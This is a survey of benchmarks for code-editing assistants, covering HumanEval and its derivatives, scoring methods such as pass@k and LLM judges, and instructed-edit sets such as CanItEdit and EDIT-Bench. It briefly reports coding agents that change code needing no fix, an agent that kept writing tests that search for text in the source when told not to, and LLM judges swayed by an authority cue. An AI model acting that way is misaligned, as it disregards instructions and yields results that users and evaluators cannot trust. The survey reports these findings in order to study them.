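# Benchmarks for code-editing assistants that test edit history, user instructions and current code together

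## What a code-editing assistant works from, and how its output is scored

A code-editing assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, proposes changes to source code while a programmer works on it. Researchers compare these assistants using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To work out what change should come next, an assistant may have the programmer's earlier edits, the current code, and sometimes a request in words. The best-known benchmarks supply only the code, or the code and a request, so a good score on them doesn't show how well an assistant would do with all three.

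A code-editing assistant is built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a great deal of text to predict which piece of text comes next. The editor combines the relevant code and other information into one long text, the model extends that text piece by piece, and the editor converts the result into a change on the screen. If the editor leaves out the programmer's last five edits, the model has no other access to them.

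### Four forms of help

Take a small Python function that adds up prices and applies a tax rate:

```python
def total(prices, rate):
    subtotal = sum(prices)
    return subtotal * (1 + rate)
```

Completion adds code after the cursor. Once the programmer has typed the first two lines and `return`, the assistant suggests `subtotal * (1 + rate)`. In VS Code the suggestion appears as dimmed "ghost text", which the programmer can accept in full or in part, or ignore by continuing to type.

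Insertion, also called infilling or fill-in-the-middle, means writing code that is missing between existing lines. Here the first and last lines exist, the second is missing, and the assistant has to produce `subtotal = sum(prices)`. It has to account for the code after the gap, because the last line uses the name `subtotal` and storing the sum under any other name would break the function.

Unlike either of these forms, an instructed edit can change code the programmer has already written. The programmer selects the finished function and types "round the result to cents", and the assistant changes the last line to `return round(subtotal * (1 + rate), 2)`. But the programmer has to stop and put the request into words, which is the main objection *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) raises against editing by chat.

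The assistant makes a next-edit suggestion without being asked. Suppose the programmer renames the parameter in the first line from `rate` to `tax_rate`. The last line still uses the old name and no longer works, so the assistant proposes the matching change there. It has to predict both where to edit and what to change. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) separates suggestions near the cursor (from two lines above it to five lines below) from long-distance ones, which may be elsewhere in the file or in another file.

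Models can also output the same edit in different formats. Some rewrite the whole changed passage, including the unchanged lines. Others produce a patch, which gives a line number, the line to delete and its replacement. A scoring rule has to give the same edit the same score in either format.

### History, current code and instruction

*CursorCore* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels the three sources of evidence H, C and U. History (H) is the record of the programmer's edits before the point where the assistant has to help. Current code (C) is the code at that point, with the cursor position or selected region if the editor records it. Instruction (U) is what the programmer asks for in words or pastes in, such as an error message. All three are evidence of the programmer's intent, meaning the change they want, whether or not they have stated it.

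Copilot's inline model, for example, receives snippets from files the programmer has recently viewed, the current file with line numbers, a list of recent edits shown as deleted and added lines, and the line with the cursor. This input includes the edit history (H) and current code (C) but no user instruction (U).

An assistant always has some code to work on, but H and U may each be missing, so there are four possible combinations. The renamed parameter shows how they differ. The first line now has `tax_rate`, but the last line still has `rate`.

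- C: The assistant can infer that the two names ought to agree. It cannot infer which of them is the newer one, so changing the first line back to `rate` would repair the function just as well.
- H, C: The record of edits shows that the programmer has just typed `tax_rate`, which settles the direction of the change. A wish that has left no trace in the edits, such as rounding to cents, stays out of reach.
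- C, U: The words "round the result to cents" give the change, and the code gives the place. But the assistant cannot interpret an instruction that points back to earlier work, such as "do the same in the invoice module", without a record of that work.
- H, C, U: The assistant can now work out what "the same" refers to. It still cannot infer details that neither the edits nor the words settle, for instance whether half a cent goes up or down.

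A task can supply all three sources without requiring all three. If the instruction reads "rename `rate` to `tax_rate` everywhere", the history adds nothing, and a model that doesn't use it scores as well as one that does. To tell whether the history mattered, a researcher needs an ablation, a comparison that removes one input and keeps everything else the same.

### Running the code

A unit test is a small program that runs the code and checks its output against the expected output. For the function above, a test might call `total([40, 60], 0.2)` and expect 120. A correct answer passes however the model has written it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced the HumanEval benchmark, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for tests because comparison with one reference solution cannot account for the many different programs that do the same thing.

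Unit tests typically err by passing wrong code, because they try only some inputs. A function that returns 120 whatever the prices would pass the test just given. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects, each with tests hidden from the model. Claude Opus 4.8 passed all the hidden tests on 85.0% of the tasks. LLM auditors then searched for further tests that the model's change failed and the project's own fix passed. After this search, only 58.2% of the tasks still counted as solved, so 134 of the 425 passing changes, nearly a third, had failed a new test. (The paper gives the loss as about a quarter of the passing changes, but its figure of 26.8 is the difference between two percentages of all 500 tasks.) Some of the 134 may be harmless, since a bug report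 can leave open what should happen on the tested input.

Tests can also fail correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks from the same set that the company's o3 model did not solve reliably, and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so any solution that used a different name failed. In other tasks, the tests checked for functions that the description never asked for. The 138 tasks were ones that a strong model kept failing, so the share of faulty tasks in the full set is probably well below 59.4%.

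The code also has to run. Lu and colleagues took their edits from large public projects with complicated dependencies and build settings, found them too difficult to execute, and compared texts instead.

Where tests do run, the usual summary is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers from a model passes all the unit tests of a task. A model can answer the same task differently each time. The researcher therefore samples n answers, counts the c correct ones, and computes

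pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n, and is unrelated to the C for current code. The fraction is the share of picks that contain only wrong answers. With n = 10 and c = 3, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to pick five answers from ten, and 21 of them miss all three correct ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, which gives 0.83, is biased. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

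The formula assumes that the n answers are independent draws from the model for the same input. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against substituting the number of test cases in a single submission for n, because the result then measures something else. For a code-editing assistant, pass@1 is usually the most relevant figure. If the model generates five suggestions and the programmer sees only one, a correct suggestion among the other four doesn't help, and there are seldom tests available while the programmer is typing to choose between them.

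### Comparing the text

Exact match is the share of predicted edits that are identical to the edit the programmer made. It doesn't require running the code, so it takes little compute and works on any project with a recorded history. Its typical error is to count a correct edit as wrong because the model wrote it differently, for example by rounding the result on a separate line when the programmer rounded it in the `return` line.

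Under exact match, an answer is also wrong if the model makes the programmer's edit and then another one. Lu and colleagues therefore added a partial match, which requires only that the programmer's edit be among those the model proposed, and a position match, which requires only that the model chose the right place. On their 210 edits, the same answers from Claude 4 Sonnet scored 46.7% by exact match, 68.6% by partial match and 80.0% by position match.

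Edit similarity gives partial credit. In its common form, it counts the single-character changes needed to turn the prediction into the reference, divides by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from one. It can favour wrong edits that closely resemble the reference. Suppose the reference is `return subtotal * (1 + rate)`. A model that writes a minus sign instead of the plus gets one character of 28 wrong and scores 0.96, though its function now subtracts the tax. A model that writes `return sum(prices) * (1 + rate)` has a correct function but scores 0.71. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, an older measure of text overlap from machine translation.

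### Asking another model, or watching the user

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It can credit a correct edit written in an unfamiliar way, and it doesn't need a working build or a single right answer. It typically errs by changing its verdict in response to things that don't affect correctness. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) changed superficial features of programs in five programming languages without changing their behaviour, and every judge it tested was affected. In one example, the judge marked a program as wrong, then as correct once a cue suggesting authority was added. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found similar shifts after small changes to the judge's prompt, such as changes in the candidates' position or wordiness.

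How much this matters depends on the task. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six current models reviewed short Python and Java programs against a written requirement. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of the correct programs when prompted for only a verdict and 5.9% when also prompted for an explanation and a fix. They accepted about 1% of the buggy programs either way. Those rates are low, but a next-edit suggestion comes without a written requirement, so the judge has to guess the programmer's intent before grading it. The results of Lu and colleagues hint at this difficulty. Their judge approved 137 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 210 answers, while 144 contained the edit the programmer made, so it rejected at least seven of those, perhaps because of the extra edits that came with them.

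The remaining method is to put the assistant in front of users and record what they do. Microsoft counts the suggestions that each user accepts, dismisses or ignores, and the characters still in place 30 seconds and five minutes after acceptance. Real programmers know their own intent, which no judge does. But they respond to the whole product, so behavioural measures mix the quality of the edit with its timing and presentation. In one Microsoft experiment, dismissals per user fell by 22.4% when the editor stopped showing ignored suggestions a second time in another form, even though the model stayed the same. Acceptance also does not prove that a suggestion is correct, since a user may accept a faulty one in order to repair it, or without noticing the fault.

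### When the right answer is no suggestion

All these measures are awkward to apply when the assistant should suggest nothing. Even a correct edit can be unwelcome. The programmer may be in the middle of a different change, or may have left the old name in place on purpose, and every suggestion takes some attention to read and reject. According to Microsoft's report, "the best response is sometimes no edit." A benchmark in which every task calls for a change gives no credit for abstention, the assistant's choice to suggest nothing.

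In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents, assistants that work through a task on their own, leave code alone when it needs no change. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the correct fix to each, and then gave the agents the original bug report. The agents still changed the code in 35 to 65% of cases. Telling the model GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first, and to leave the code alone if the bug was gone, raised the rate at which it correctly made no change from 60.5% to 88.5%.

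The same instruction made results worse on 150 tasks where the earlier fix was faulty and the code still needed work. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone 77.3% of the time without the instruction and 93.6% of the time with it. An assistant that never suggests anything would get a perfect score on the first set of tasks and zero on the second, so an abstention rate means little unless the test also includes cases where the programmer needed help.

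## HumanEval and the tests derived from it: completion, insertion, instructions and repair

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python completion problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Researchers have since adapted them to test insertion, instruction-following, repair and programming in other languages, and GitHub has its own augmented version. Much of the published evidence on code models therefore comes from the same 164 problems.

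### The original problems

Each problem gives the model a signature (the line with the function's name and parameters) and a docstring, which is a description in words at the top of the function, often with examples. Unit tests that the model doesn't see then check the code it writes. This is the first problem together with a solution, with the description and variable names shortened:

```python
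def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    """Are any two numbers closer together than the threshold?
    >>> has_close_elements([1.0, 2.0, 3.0], 0.5)
    False
    """
    for i, a in enumerate(numbers):
        for j, b in enumerate(numbers):
            if i != j:
                distance = abs(a - b)
                if distance < threshold:
                    return True
    return False
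```

In HumanEval the model sees everything down to the closing quotation marks and has to write the seven lines below them.

Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because their model, Codex, was trained on public code from GitHub, where solutions to existing exercises were easy to find. More than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces, so a test built from those problems could have measured recall of existing solutions instead of programming skill.

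The problems resemble simple interview questions, but they were hard for the models of the time. With one answer per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of them, GPT-J, an open model, solved 11.4%, and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2% of the problems at least once. Difficulty varied widely. Codex could add one to every number in a list 90% of the time, but it succeeded only once in 200 tries at undoing a cipher that rotates letters in groups of three. The cipher problem is unusual because the model is also given the working encoding function and has to read it to write the reverse.

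### Taking a piece out of a finished function

One way to test insertion is to remove part of a correct solution and ask the model to restore it. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (Bavarian, Jun and colleagues, 2022) uses three versions. Two come from earlier work by Fried and colleagues. One removes a single line (1,033 tasks), and the other removes several consecutive lines (5,815 tasks). The paper adds a third, which removes a randomly chosen span (1,640 tasks, ten per problem).

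With `has_close_elements`, a single-line task might remove the line that computes the distance. The model still sees the docstring, the loops above the gap and this line below it:

```python
                if distance < threshold:
```

The surrounding code nearly determines the answer, because the missing code has to define `distance` and the docstring explains what it means. A multi-line task might remove both loops and leave only the final `return False`. A random span can begin and end in the middle of a word. For example, the code before the gap might stop at `dist` and the code after it resume at `reshold:`, so the model has to finish `distance`, write the code in between, and end with the `th` of `threshold`.

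In an insertion task, the model has to stop where its text joins the code after the gap. Bavarian and colleagues trained their models by cutting documents into three pieces and moving the middle piece to the end, so that a model could read the text on both sides before it wrote the middle. A common failure was to keep writing without connecting to the code after the gap. In ordinary completion a researcher can trim the excess, but trimming an insertion doesn't make it connect to the code that follows.

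Scores depended heavily on the shape of the gap. One of their large models passed 62.2% of the single-line tasks, 42.0% of the random-span tasks and 30.5% of the multi-line tasks. The kind of gap used in training also mattered. A medium-sized model trained only on gaps made of whole lines passed 58.6% of the single-line tasks and 1.5% of the random-span tasks. When the training gaps could begin and end at any character, the scores were 55.7% and 32.1%. A programmer's cursor is often in the middle of a word, so a single-line score alone would have hidden a serious weakness in the model trained on whole lines.

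### Putting the request into words

Chat-style models are trained to respond to requests, but HumanEval gives them a half-written function to complete. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released InstructHumanEval, which turns the 164 problems into instructions. In one problem, for example, the model gets an instruction to write `has_close_elements`, followed by the description from the docstring. The information and the hidden tests are the same as in HumanEval. Researchers can use InstructHumanEval to compare models trained for conversation, but the models still write new code rather than edit existing code.

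Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *OctoPack*, came closer to editing with HumanEvalPack, which has a synthesis task much like InstructHumanEval and adds repair and explanation. For the repair task, HumanEvalFix, they inserted one bug by hand into each of the 164 solutions in each of six programming languages. In `has_close_elements` they removed `abs`, so the line reads `distance = a - b`. The loops visit every pair in both orders, and one order gives a difference of zero or less, so with any positive threshold the function returns `True` for every list of two or more numbers, including the docstring example that should return `False`.

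The model gets this faulty function without its docstring, along with unit tests and the instruction "Fix bugs in has_close_elements." It has to infer what the function should do from the code and tests. GPT-4 repaired 47.0% of the Python functions. In an easier version, Muennighoff and colleagues supplied the docstring instead of the tests, and GPT-4's score rose to 88.4%.

GPT-4 solved 86.6% of the same problems when it had only the description and wrote each function from scratch. Adding the faulty code raised the score to that second figure, a gain of 1.8 points, or three problems out of 164. As Muennighoff and colleagues point out, a model that has the docstring can ignore the faulty function and write a new one. The version with the docstring supplies current code (C) and an instruction (U) but hardly requires the code. GPT-4 is a 2023 model and its scores are out of date, but the flaw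 is in the design of the task, so it applies to newer models too.

In the version without the docstring, models commonly returned the faulty function unchanged. They also had most trouble when the repair required deleting code, such as removing the `+ 1.0` from a function that returned `number % 1.0 + 1.0`. GPT-4 repaired 38.7% of the bugs that required a deletion, compared with 56.0% of those with a wrong operator. WizardCoder, an open model, repaired 11.0% of the bugs that required a deletion and 45.1% of those with a wrong value. Completion and insertion tests only require adding code, so they cannot detect either weakness.

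In HumanEvalExplain, the explanation task, the model first describes a correct function in words, within a character limit (213 for `has_close_elements`). Muennighoff and colleagues remove from the description any stretch of 20 or more characters copied from the solution. The same model then rewrites the function from its own description, and unit tests check the result. This avoids grading prose, but it mixes several skills, since a model can fail by misreading the code, overrunning the length limit, or writing poor code from a good description. GPT-4 scored 64.6% in Python.

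### Other programming languages

HumanEval covers only Python, but researchers have extended it to other languages. *CodeGeeX* (2023) introduced HumanEval-X, in which people translated the problems into C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. It includes a generation task like the original and a task in which the model translates a function from one language to another. The paper's 13-billion-parameter model, also called CodeGeeX, solved 22.9% of the Python problems and 14.4% of the Go problems with one attempt at each. According to Hugging Face, people also translated the problems in HumanEvalPack and cleaned them more than those in HumanEval-X.

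The other way is to translate the problems automatically. *MultiPL-E* (2022) used rule-based translators to convert HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short Python tasks, into 18 more languages. According to *StarCoder* (2023), the translators convert the signature, the docstring and the checks in the unit tests. For the JavaScript version of `has_close_elements`, the model gets a JavaScript signature and the same description, and JavaScript tests check its answer. *MultiPL-E* left out three HumanEval problems that did not fit the format.

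Translating by rule makes it easy to add a language because nobody has to write solutions in it. But insertion and repair tasks start from a finished solution, so creating them in MultiPL-E's new languages takes further work. Both methods also keep the content of the problems, so the translated versions test whether a model can use the syntax and libraries of Rust or Go, but the algorithms are the same as in Python.

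### More tests for the same problems

Some wrong programs pass HumanEval's tests. Chen and colleagues reported an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, counted 9.6, but four problems with more than 100 automatic checks each raise that average. One problem is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's answer passed all the original tests even though it sorted the elements and then put them into a set, which doesn't preserve order.

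Liu and colleagues built a system called EvalPlus to generate more tests. It works in four steps:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and writes about 30 new inputs per problem that are likely to cause trouble.
2. A program makes many small changes to these inputs. It might add one to a number, or repeat or remove an item in a list. Repeating the 2.0 in `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]` changes the right answer for `has_close_elements` from `False` to `True`, which catches any program that wrongly skips equal numbers.
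3. Hand-written rules for 83 of the problems discard inputs that the function was never meant to accept.
4. The system runs the model's program and the reference solution on each remaining input. The model fails if the outputs differ.

The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Scores fell by different amounts, so the ranking also changed. The open model Phind-CodeLlama scored below ChatGPT on HumanEval, with 71.3%, but above it on HumanEval+, with 67.1%.

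The method depends on correct reference solutions, and Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of the 164. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The reference solution for checking dates rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, and none of the original tests revealed the mistake. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions for HumanEval+.

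### Scores in 2026

HumanEval no longer separates the strongest models. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), frontier models now score 95% or more on both HumanEval and MBPP, and most of the remaining errors come from faults in the datasets. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a model scoring 95% fails about eight, and the statistical margin of error at that level is roughly three points either way. A difference between 95% and 97% therefore doesn't reliably show which model is better. In 2023, the extra tests in HumanEval+ gave the strongest models some room to improve again, but Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies, describes HumanEval+ as near its ceiling for these models and useful only as a "legacy anchor" for comparison with earlier work.

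High scores may also come partly from contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues wrote new problems to avoid this, but published them on GitHub, where they could end up in later models' training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other routes. Blog posts and teaching materials discuss benchmark problems, collections of practice questions for chat models include similar ones, and some developers deliberately add test items to raise their scores. Filters that search training data for matching text miss reworded or translated problems.

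Some evidence suggests that having benchmark problems in the training data affects scores. Kadam cites work that found substantial overlap between popular code benchmarks and open training collections, with higher scores on the overlapping problems. Those problems might also be easier, since common exercises attract many solutions. More evidence comes from Kadam's own experiment, which applied ten techniques for improving code quality, such as having the model revise its own answer, to four models. On the two models with the highest initial scores, almost every technique lowered the HumanEval+ result, in one case by 9.94 points. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training had ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

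Memorisation would explain this contrast, since a technique that changes the first answer may replace a remembered solution with a worse one. But a score near the maximum also has more room to fall than to rise, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of memorisation. For closed models, nobody outside the company can check the training data, and the size of the effect on any one score is unknown.

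The tests derived from HumanEval share its contamination problem, however large that problem is. A model that has memorised `has_close_elements` can fill a gap in it, repair it or write it in Go without relying much on the code in the prompt. Muennighoff and colleagues wrote new bugs for their repair task, but the correct answer is still the published function. They noted that many training datasets already exclude HumanEval problems, which would protect their extension too. They warned, however, that this might not hold for models such as GPT-4.

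### Which sources of evidence the tests supply

The table shows what the model receives in each test. None of the tests includes a history of edits (H). A docstring serves as an instruction, but the table lists it as current code (C) because it is part of the file. The table lists a description as an instruction (U) only where the model receives it as a request.

| Test | H | C | U | What the model gets |
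|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval and HumanEval+ | No | Yes | No | Signature and docstring |
| Single-line, multi-line and random-span insertion | No | Yes | No | Docstring and a correct solution with a gap |
| InstructHumanEval and HumanEvalPack synthesis | No | Signature at most | Yes | A request that contains the description |
| HumanEvalFix | No | Yes | Yes | A finished function with one bug, unit tests and a request to fix it |
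| HumanEvalFix with docstring | No | Yes | Yes | The same function, its docstring and a request to fix it |
| HumanEvalExplain | No | First step only | Yes | A correct function to describe, then the model's own description |
| HumanEval-X, generation | No | Yes | No | Signature and docstring in the chosen language |
| HumanEval-X, translation | No | Yes | No | The function in another language |
| MultiPL-E | No | Yes | No | Translated signature and docstring |

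Researchers who want edit histories for HumanEval problems have to write or record them. In APEval, an extension of HumanEval, Jiang and colleagues did this for some of the problems. CanItEdit, a benchmark for instructed edits, does not use HumanEval's functions.

The code in these tests is also much tidier than code in the middle of an edit. In a completion task, everything before the cursor is correct and there is nothing after it. In an insertion task, the code on both sides of the gap comes from one finished solution, so the two sides are consistent with each other. HumanEvalFix does use incorrect code, but each function has exactly one bug and still runs, and the instruction indicates that something is wrong.

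Most of the tests also describe the programmer's intent almost completely. Liu and colleagues object that the descriptions are often vague, for example about which inputs a function should accept or how it should handle errors. These gaps can make a capable model lose points, but they concern edge cases rather than the main task. The docstring of `has_close_elements` doesn't specify how to handle a negative threshold, but the function's purpose is clear. The default version of HumanEvalFix omits the description but still gives the model the function's name and tests that define correct behaviour. HumanEvalExplain also omits it, but gives the model a correct function to start from.

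### Why a high score says little about a half-revised file

Suppose a programmer decides that `has_close_elements` should return the two close numbers instead of `True`. They have changed one line so far, and the function now ends like this:

```python
                if distance < threshold:
                    return a, b
    return False
```

The docstring is still phrased as a yes-or-no question, and the last line still returns `False`. The programmer will probably want to change that line to `return None`, then update the docstring and any code that calls the function. An assistant that sees only the current file has good reason to treat `return a, b` as the mistake, because the name, the docstring and the last line all suggest a function that returns `True` or `False`. Restoring `return True` would be the correct answer if this code appeared in HumanEvalFix, but in the editor it would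 undo the change the programmer just made.

As with the renamed parameter, a record of the edits would show which line is newer. HumanEval and its derivatives never require a model to judge this. In all of them, the docstring is correct whenever the model is given one, and the code has to match it. A model that always trusts the docstring could therefore score 100%, but it would be a poor assistant whenever a programmer changes the code before the description.

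The tests also specify where the change goes. The model writes at the end of the prompt, fills a marked gap or rewrites one named function. For a next-edit suggestion, it would have to find the place itself. The tests can't measure abstention either, because even HumanEvalFix contains no correct functions that the model should leave alone.

A high HumanEval score does not carry over even to all completion tasks. *DevBench* (2026) tested models on completion tasks in six languages, with problems informed by how developers work. None of the models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several frontier reasoning models, passed more than 44%. The tasks were deliberately made harder, so the gap between 44% and 95% reflects added difficulty as well as realism. They still required the same kind of help as HumanEval's tasks, with no history to interpret or old code to revise.

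### The case for keeping them

These tests remain useful for narrower questions. They are easy to run because each problem is one short function that doesn't depend on a large project, and a computer can grade thousands of answers without human help. EvalPlus can cut its average of 764 tests per problem to about 16 with little loss. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the reduced set and 76.2% on the full one. Bavarian and colleagues tracked a model's progress during training with a version of their random-span test that had one task per problem.

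These tests are also easy to repeat. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) used HumanEval+ to compare prompts that differed in format, persona and urgency. The model gave one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely next token, which removes random variation between answers. The problems and tests stayed fixed, so a change in score could be traced to the prompt. Kadam's results suggest checking that a loss on HumanEval+ also appears on newer problems before treating it as a general effect.

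These tests run the code, which gives them an advantage over measures of how well a model predicts text. Bavarian and colleagues varied the share of training documents that they cut and rearranged to teach models insertion. A larger share barely changed how well the models predicted the missing text, but it clearly raised the number of gaps they filled correctly. HumanEval scores stayed much the same whatever the share, so the completion test alone would not have shown the improvement.

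Separate tests can also reveal that a model has gained one skill and lost another. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, compared base models, which have learned only to continue or fill in text, with versions of the same models that had further training on instructions. The instruction-trained versions were better at following requests but often worse at infilling. Some of their failures came from unnecessary code, such as an extra condition that caused a runtime error. Chang and colleagues then did their own instruction training on a base model and tested it at several stages. Its ability to follow instructions improved while its infilling generally declined. For an assistant that has to do both, a good average score could obscure that loss, which is a reason to report the insertion score separately even when a broader test is available.

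## Instructed edits: tasks written for a test and requests collected from working programmers

Every HumanEvalFix task is to fix the bugs in a named function. Programmers also ask for new features, faster code or a different library, and they word these requests in many ways. Several benchmarks cover this wider range of edits. Like HumanEvalFix, they supply current code (C) and an instruction (U) but no edit history (H). Researchers wrote most of the tasks, but for EDIT-Bench they collected requests from programmers at work, which made the wording more realistic and the answers much harder to score.

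### Tasks written for the purpose

*Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced CanItEdit, a set of 105 Python problems that eight experienced programmers wrote by hand. Each problem has a starting program (42.5 lines on average), a finished version, hidden tests and two instructions, one detailed and one terse. The problems are split equally between correcting errors, meeting new requirements and improving existing code. An automatic check confirmed that the finished version passed every test and that the starting program failed at least one. If the starting program passed every test, a model could score by returning it unchanged, as models often did on HumanEvalFix.

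EditEval has 194 problems, also written by annotators, but its programs are much shorter, averaging 258 characters compared with 1,309 in CanItEdit, according to *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Cassano and colleagues object that the results of the original evaluation are hard to reproduce because it used labels from GPT-4 and from people.

*CodeEditorBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds its editing tasks from competitive programming problems. The tasks include debugging and polishing code in several programming languages. According to Cassano and colleagues, the prompts are fixed, so the benchmark can't measure how well a model handles requests phrased in different ways.

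Aider Polyglot consists of 225 programming exercises, and companies have cited it as a measure of editing ability when releasing models. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model whose code fails the unit tests sees the error messages and tries again, and the main score is the share of exercises solved within two attempts. This is more generous than pass@1, which allows no feedback. The instructions average 606 characters, about a hundred words, so they leave less to infer than a typical request typed into an editor.

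### One edit, two wordings

CanItEdit pairs a terse instruction with a detailed one for the same change. In one problem, a class called `C4` represents rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. The terse instruction is "Edit the C4 class and its methods to represent the C8 group instead". The detailed one lists the four angles the class has now and the eight it should have. In another problem, the model has to write a noughts-and-crosses strategy that beats an existing one. The terse instruction contains little more than that request, while the detailed one first describes the classes already in the file. The terse instructions, which Cassano and colleagues call "lazy", average 36 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and the detailed ones average 82.

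All 19 models in the main comparison scored lower with the lazy instructions, by 8.68 points on average. GPT-4 fell from 63.3% to 52.0%. Newer models have since overtaken these, but the comparison is well controlled because the code and tests stay the same and only the wording of the instructions differs.

Some of the information missing from the lazy instructions was in the code, so a model that reads the noughts-and-crosses file carefully doesn't need a description of its classes. Extra attempts also made up for much of the loss. In a separate run with more varied sampling, GPT-4 solved 63.7% of the problems with one attempt at the detailed instruction and 64.6% with ten attempts at the lazy one. It could often produce the intended edit from the lazy instruction, but not reliably on the first try.

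The lazy instructions are short, but most of them aren't vague. The resulting program has to pass the same tests, so the instructions must convey any names the tests rely on. In a task that turns one function into a set of classes, the lazy instruction still names four classes and two methods. A programmer who wanted tidier code might have typed "make this object-oriented" and accepted any sensible names. The 8.68-point drop therefore measures the effect of brevity when the intent is still fairly clear, and truly ambiguous instructions may lower scores further.

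Short requests are also the most common. Among a million chatbot conversations, Cassano and colleagues found 4,188 that contained code, and 831 of those included a request to edit it. Almost all the edit requests they examined were lazy, such as "change this code to python".

CanItEdit also measures how much code a model adds that nobody asked for, which unit tests miss. For answers that pass the tests, Cassano and colleagues calculate the share of changed lines that the tests never run. In one task, the model had to change the order in which a method called `flatten` reads a table of numbers. A small model did so correctly but also added an `unflatten` method, and two thirds of its changed lines counted as excess. The measure doesn't count unwanted changes to lines that the tests do run, so it can miss a needless rewrite of working code.

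### Collecting requests in the editor

Chi and colleagues built an extension for VS Code that imitates the edit features of Copilot and Cursor. A user highlighted some code, typed a short request, and saw answers from two models. The extension recorded the request, the file, the highlighted region, the cursor position and the user's choice. The 458 users received free access to strong models instead of payment. They could turn off the recording, which Chi and colleagues recommended for sensitive code, so commercial code is probably underrepresented. Several of the same researchers had earlier worked on Copilot Arena, a similar project that compared completions.

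The users accepted 2,672 edits. Chi and colleagues kept only those in Python or JavaScript, just over 1,700. They then removed near-duplicates, which arose when users tried similar requests on the same code to compare models. They also removed trivial requests, such as adding one parameter, and stylistic ones, such as adding a comment. About 470 problems remained, and the team managed to write working tests for 109 of them, or 4% of the accepted edits.

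The filtering changed the mix of problems. According to a more detailed count in the paper's appendix, 104 of 370 Python problems got working tests, but only 9 of 100 JavaScript problems did. The benchmark includes neither PHP nor HTML, which made up 18% and 7% of the code that users worked on. Starting from accepted edits also leaves out requests where users rejected both answers, which happened in 14.6% of their votes. These may include some of the hardest requests.

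The original requests were in English, Russian, Chinese, Polish and Spanish. Chi and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate each problem into the other four languages, which brought the total to 540 problems.

### Writing tests for somebody else's request

The collected data contained no tests, so five experienced programmers wrote them. They saw the request, the file, the highlighted region and the cursor position, along with example solutions from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tests had to follow the user's intent and accept different ways of implementing it. A second annotator then reviewed each set of tests.

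Chi and colleagues first tried having a coding agent, such as Claude Code, write the tests. The agent often wrote tests that searched the source code for particular text, even when told not to. For the request "round the result to cents", such a test might check that the file contains `round(`. It would fail a correct function that rounds with Python's `decimal` module, and pass one that rounds the tax rate instead of the total. In a fully automatic version of the process, every model scored 0%, so the tests were either broken or too narrow. Chi and colleagues suspect that the agent couldn't work out what the users wanted. They kept it for installing packages and preparing the environment, which it did well. An earlier version of the benchmark, *EditBench*, had combined agent-written tests with human checking and revision.

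The annotators dropped any problem that was still too ambiguous after they checked the highlighted region and the cursor. One problem they kept has only the word "remove" as its instruction. The user had highlighted nothing, so the request was unlikely to mean deleting a passage. The file contained faulty functions named `remove_vertex` and `remove_edge`, and the annotators concluded that the user wanted them fixed.

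That reading is plausible, but the annotators had to infer it from a single snapshot of the file. A record of the last few edits might have shown the user typing those two functions, or doing something else. It might also have clarified some of the requests that the annotators dropped. EDIT-Bench doesn't include edit history, and its filter also removes the problems for which history would have been most useful.

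### What the requests look like

The table compares requests from EDIT-Bench with annotators' instructions for the same kind of edit. The instruction about an event loop is the start of an error message that the user pasted in.

| Kind of edit | Collected from a user | Written for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Add a feature | "add example usage" | "Add a function 'filter_odd_numbers' to filter odd numbers using lambda function" (EditEval) |
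| Change a feature | "do not use R style, use python style" | "Change `flatten` to flatten lists left to right, top down" (CanItEdit) |
| Fix an error | "RuntimeError: Cannot close a running event loop" | "Fix combination_unlimited_rep() so that it returns the right result" (CanItEdit) |
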